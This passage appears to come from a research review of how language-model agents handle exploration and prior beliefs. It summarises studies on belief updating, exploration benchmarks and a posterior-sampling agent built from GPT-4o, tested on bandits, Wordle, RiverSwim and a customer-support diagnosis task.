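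People lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy through poor conclusions and 1.5 through poor choices of which button to press. Models using extended reasoning, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, lost 2.9 points through poor conclusions and 5.1 through poor presses. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points, but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. In one game, gpt-oss-20b kept favouring button C at low reasoning effort after the evidence had shifted to button A, but switched at high effort. Reasoning therefore helps a model give up an early belief more than it helps the model seek out evidence.

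A prior can also lose influence too quickly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models that proposed batches of candidates to test. Their beliefs changed most after the first batch of results, which seemed to overwrite most of the prior, and later changes were better calibrated. Prior knowledge helped on average but unreliably, and the paper rules out sticking to the prior as the reason. This behaviour may differ from OLMo's because a batch returns results on many candidates at once, while a model that keeps choosing the same arm sees results only for that arm.

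Newer models can explore thoroughly when exploring is the task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models had 100 steps to gather information in an unfamiliar environment, with no other goal. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 90% of the checkpoints, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1. Exploring first then raised Claude's success rate on later tasks by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 2.0. The experiment doesn't test whether a model will give up a good reward to check a doubtful option, which is the decision that a biased prior distorts.

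### Posterior sampling carried out by language models

A designer can also choose the exploration rule in advance and use language models only to carry out its steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) does this with posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. One model keeps a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty, and revises it after each episode. A second reads the summary and writes one plausible hypothesis about the environment. A third acts as though the hypothesis were true. All three models were GPT-4o unless stated otherwise.

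The simplest test was a bandit with five arms over 100 rounds, in which one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The summary began with a Beta(1,1) prior for each arm, described in words, and GPT-4o then kept the counts without further prompting. The results depended heavily on the temperature of the sampling model, a setting that controls how random its output is. At temperatures up to 1, in many runs the sampling model's hypothesis favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent acted greedily. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling.

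That comparison used 20 runs per temperature, against 1,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling, and each run lasted only 100 rounds. The maximum regret over that span is 20, and pulling arms at random gives a regret of 16. Arumugam and Griffiths expected that regret at the lower temperatures would keep growing in proportion to time in longer runs.

Temperature is also a poor substitute for the width of a posterior. Draws should have a standard deviation of 0.20 under Beta(3,2) and 0.02 under Beta(300,200). Since the temperature is the same in both cases, the narrowing has to come from how the model uses the counts. A short program could sample exactly from either distribution.

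Language models are more useful where no simple formula exists. In a combination lock task with 720 possible codes and eight attempts, and in the word game Wordle with six attempts, the posterior-sampling agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents. None of its prompts asked it to explore. In Wordle, the best rival design did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when the rival used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o.

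Environments where moves have random outcomes were harder. In RiverSwim, an agent can drift downstream for a tiny reward or swim upstream for a large one, but each attempt to move upstream succeeds only 35% of the time. Even with a river of three states, GPT-4o failed to keep track of what it had learned about each move. OpenAI's o1-mini matched ordinary posterior sampling over 40 runs, but its planning failed on a longer river.

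In the last task, the agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. The list sometimes left out the true cause, and posterior sampling has no step that adds missing causes. Even so, no other design did statistically significantly better than posterior sampling. When Arumugam and Griffiths gave GPT-4o the true cause as one possibility and let it choose the probability, the posterior sampling agent did far better than the others. They could do this because the dataset recorded the true cause, which a real support agent would not know.
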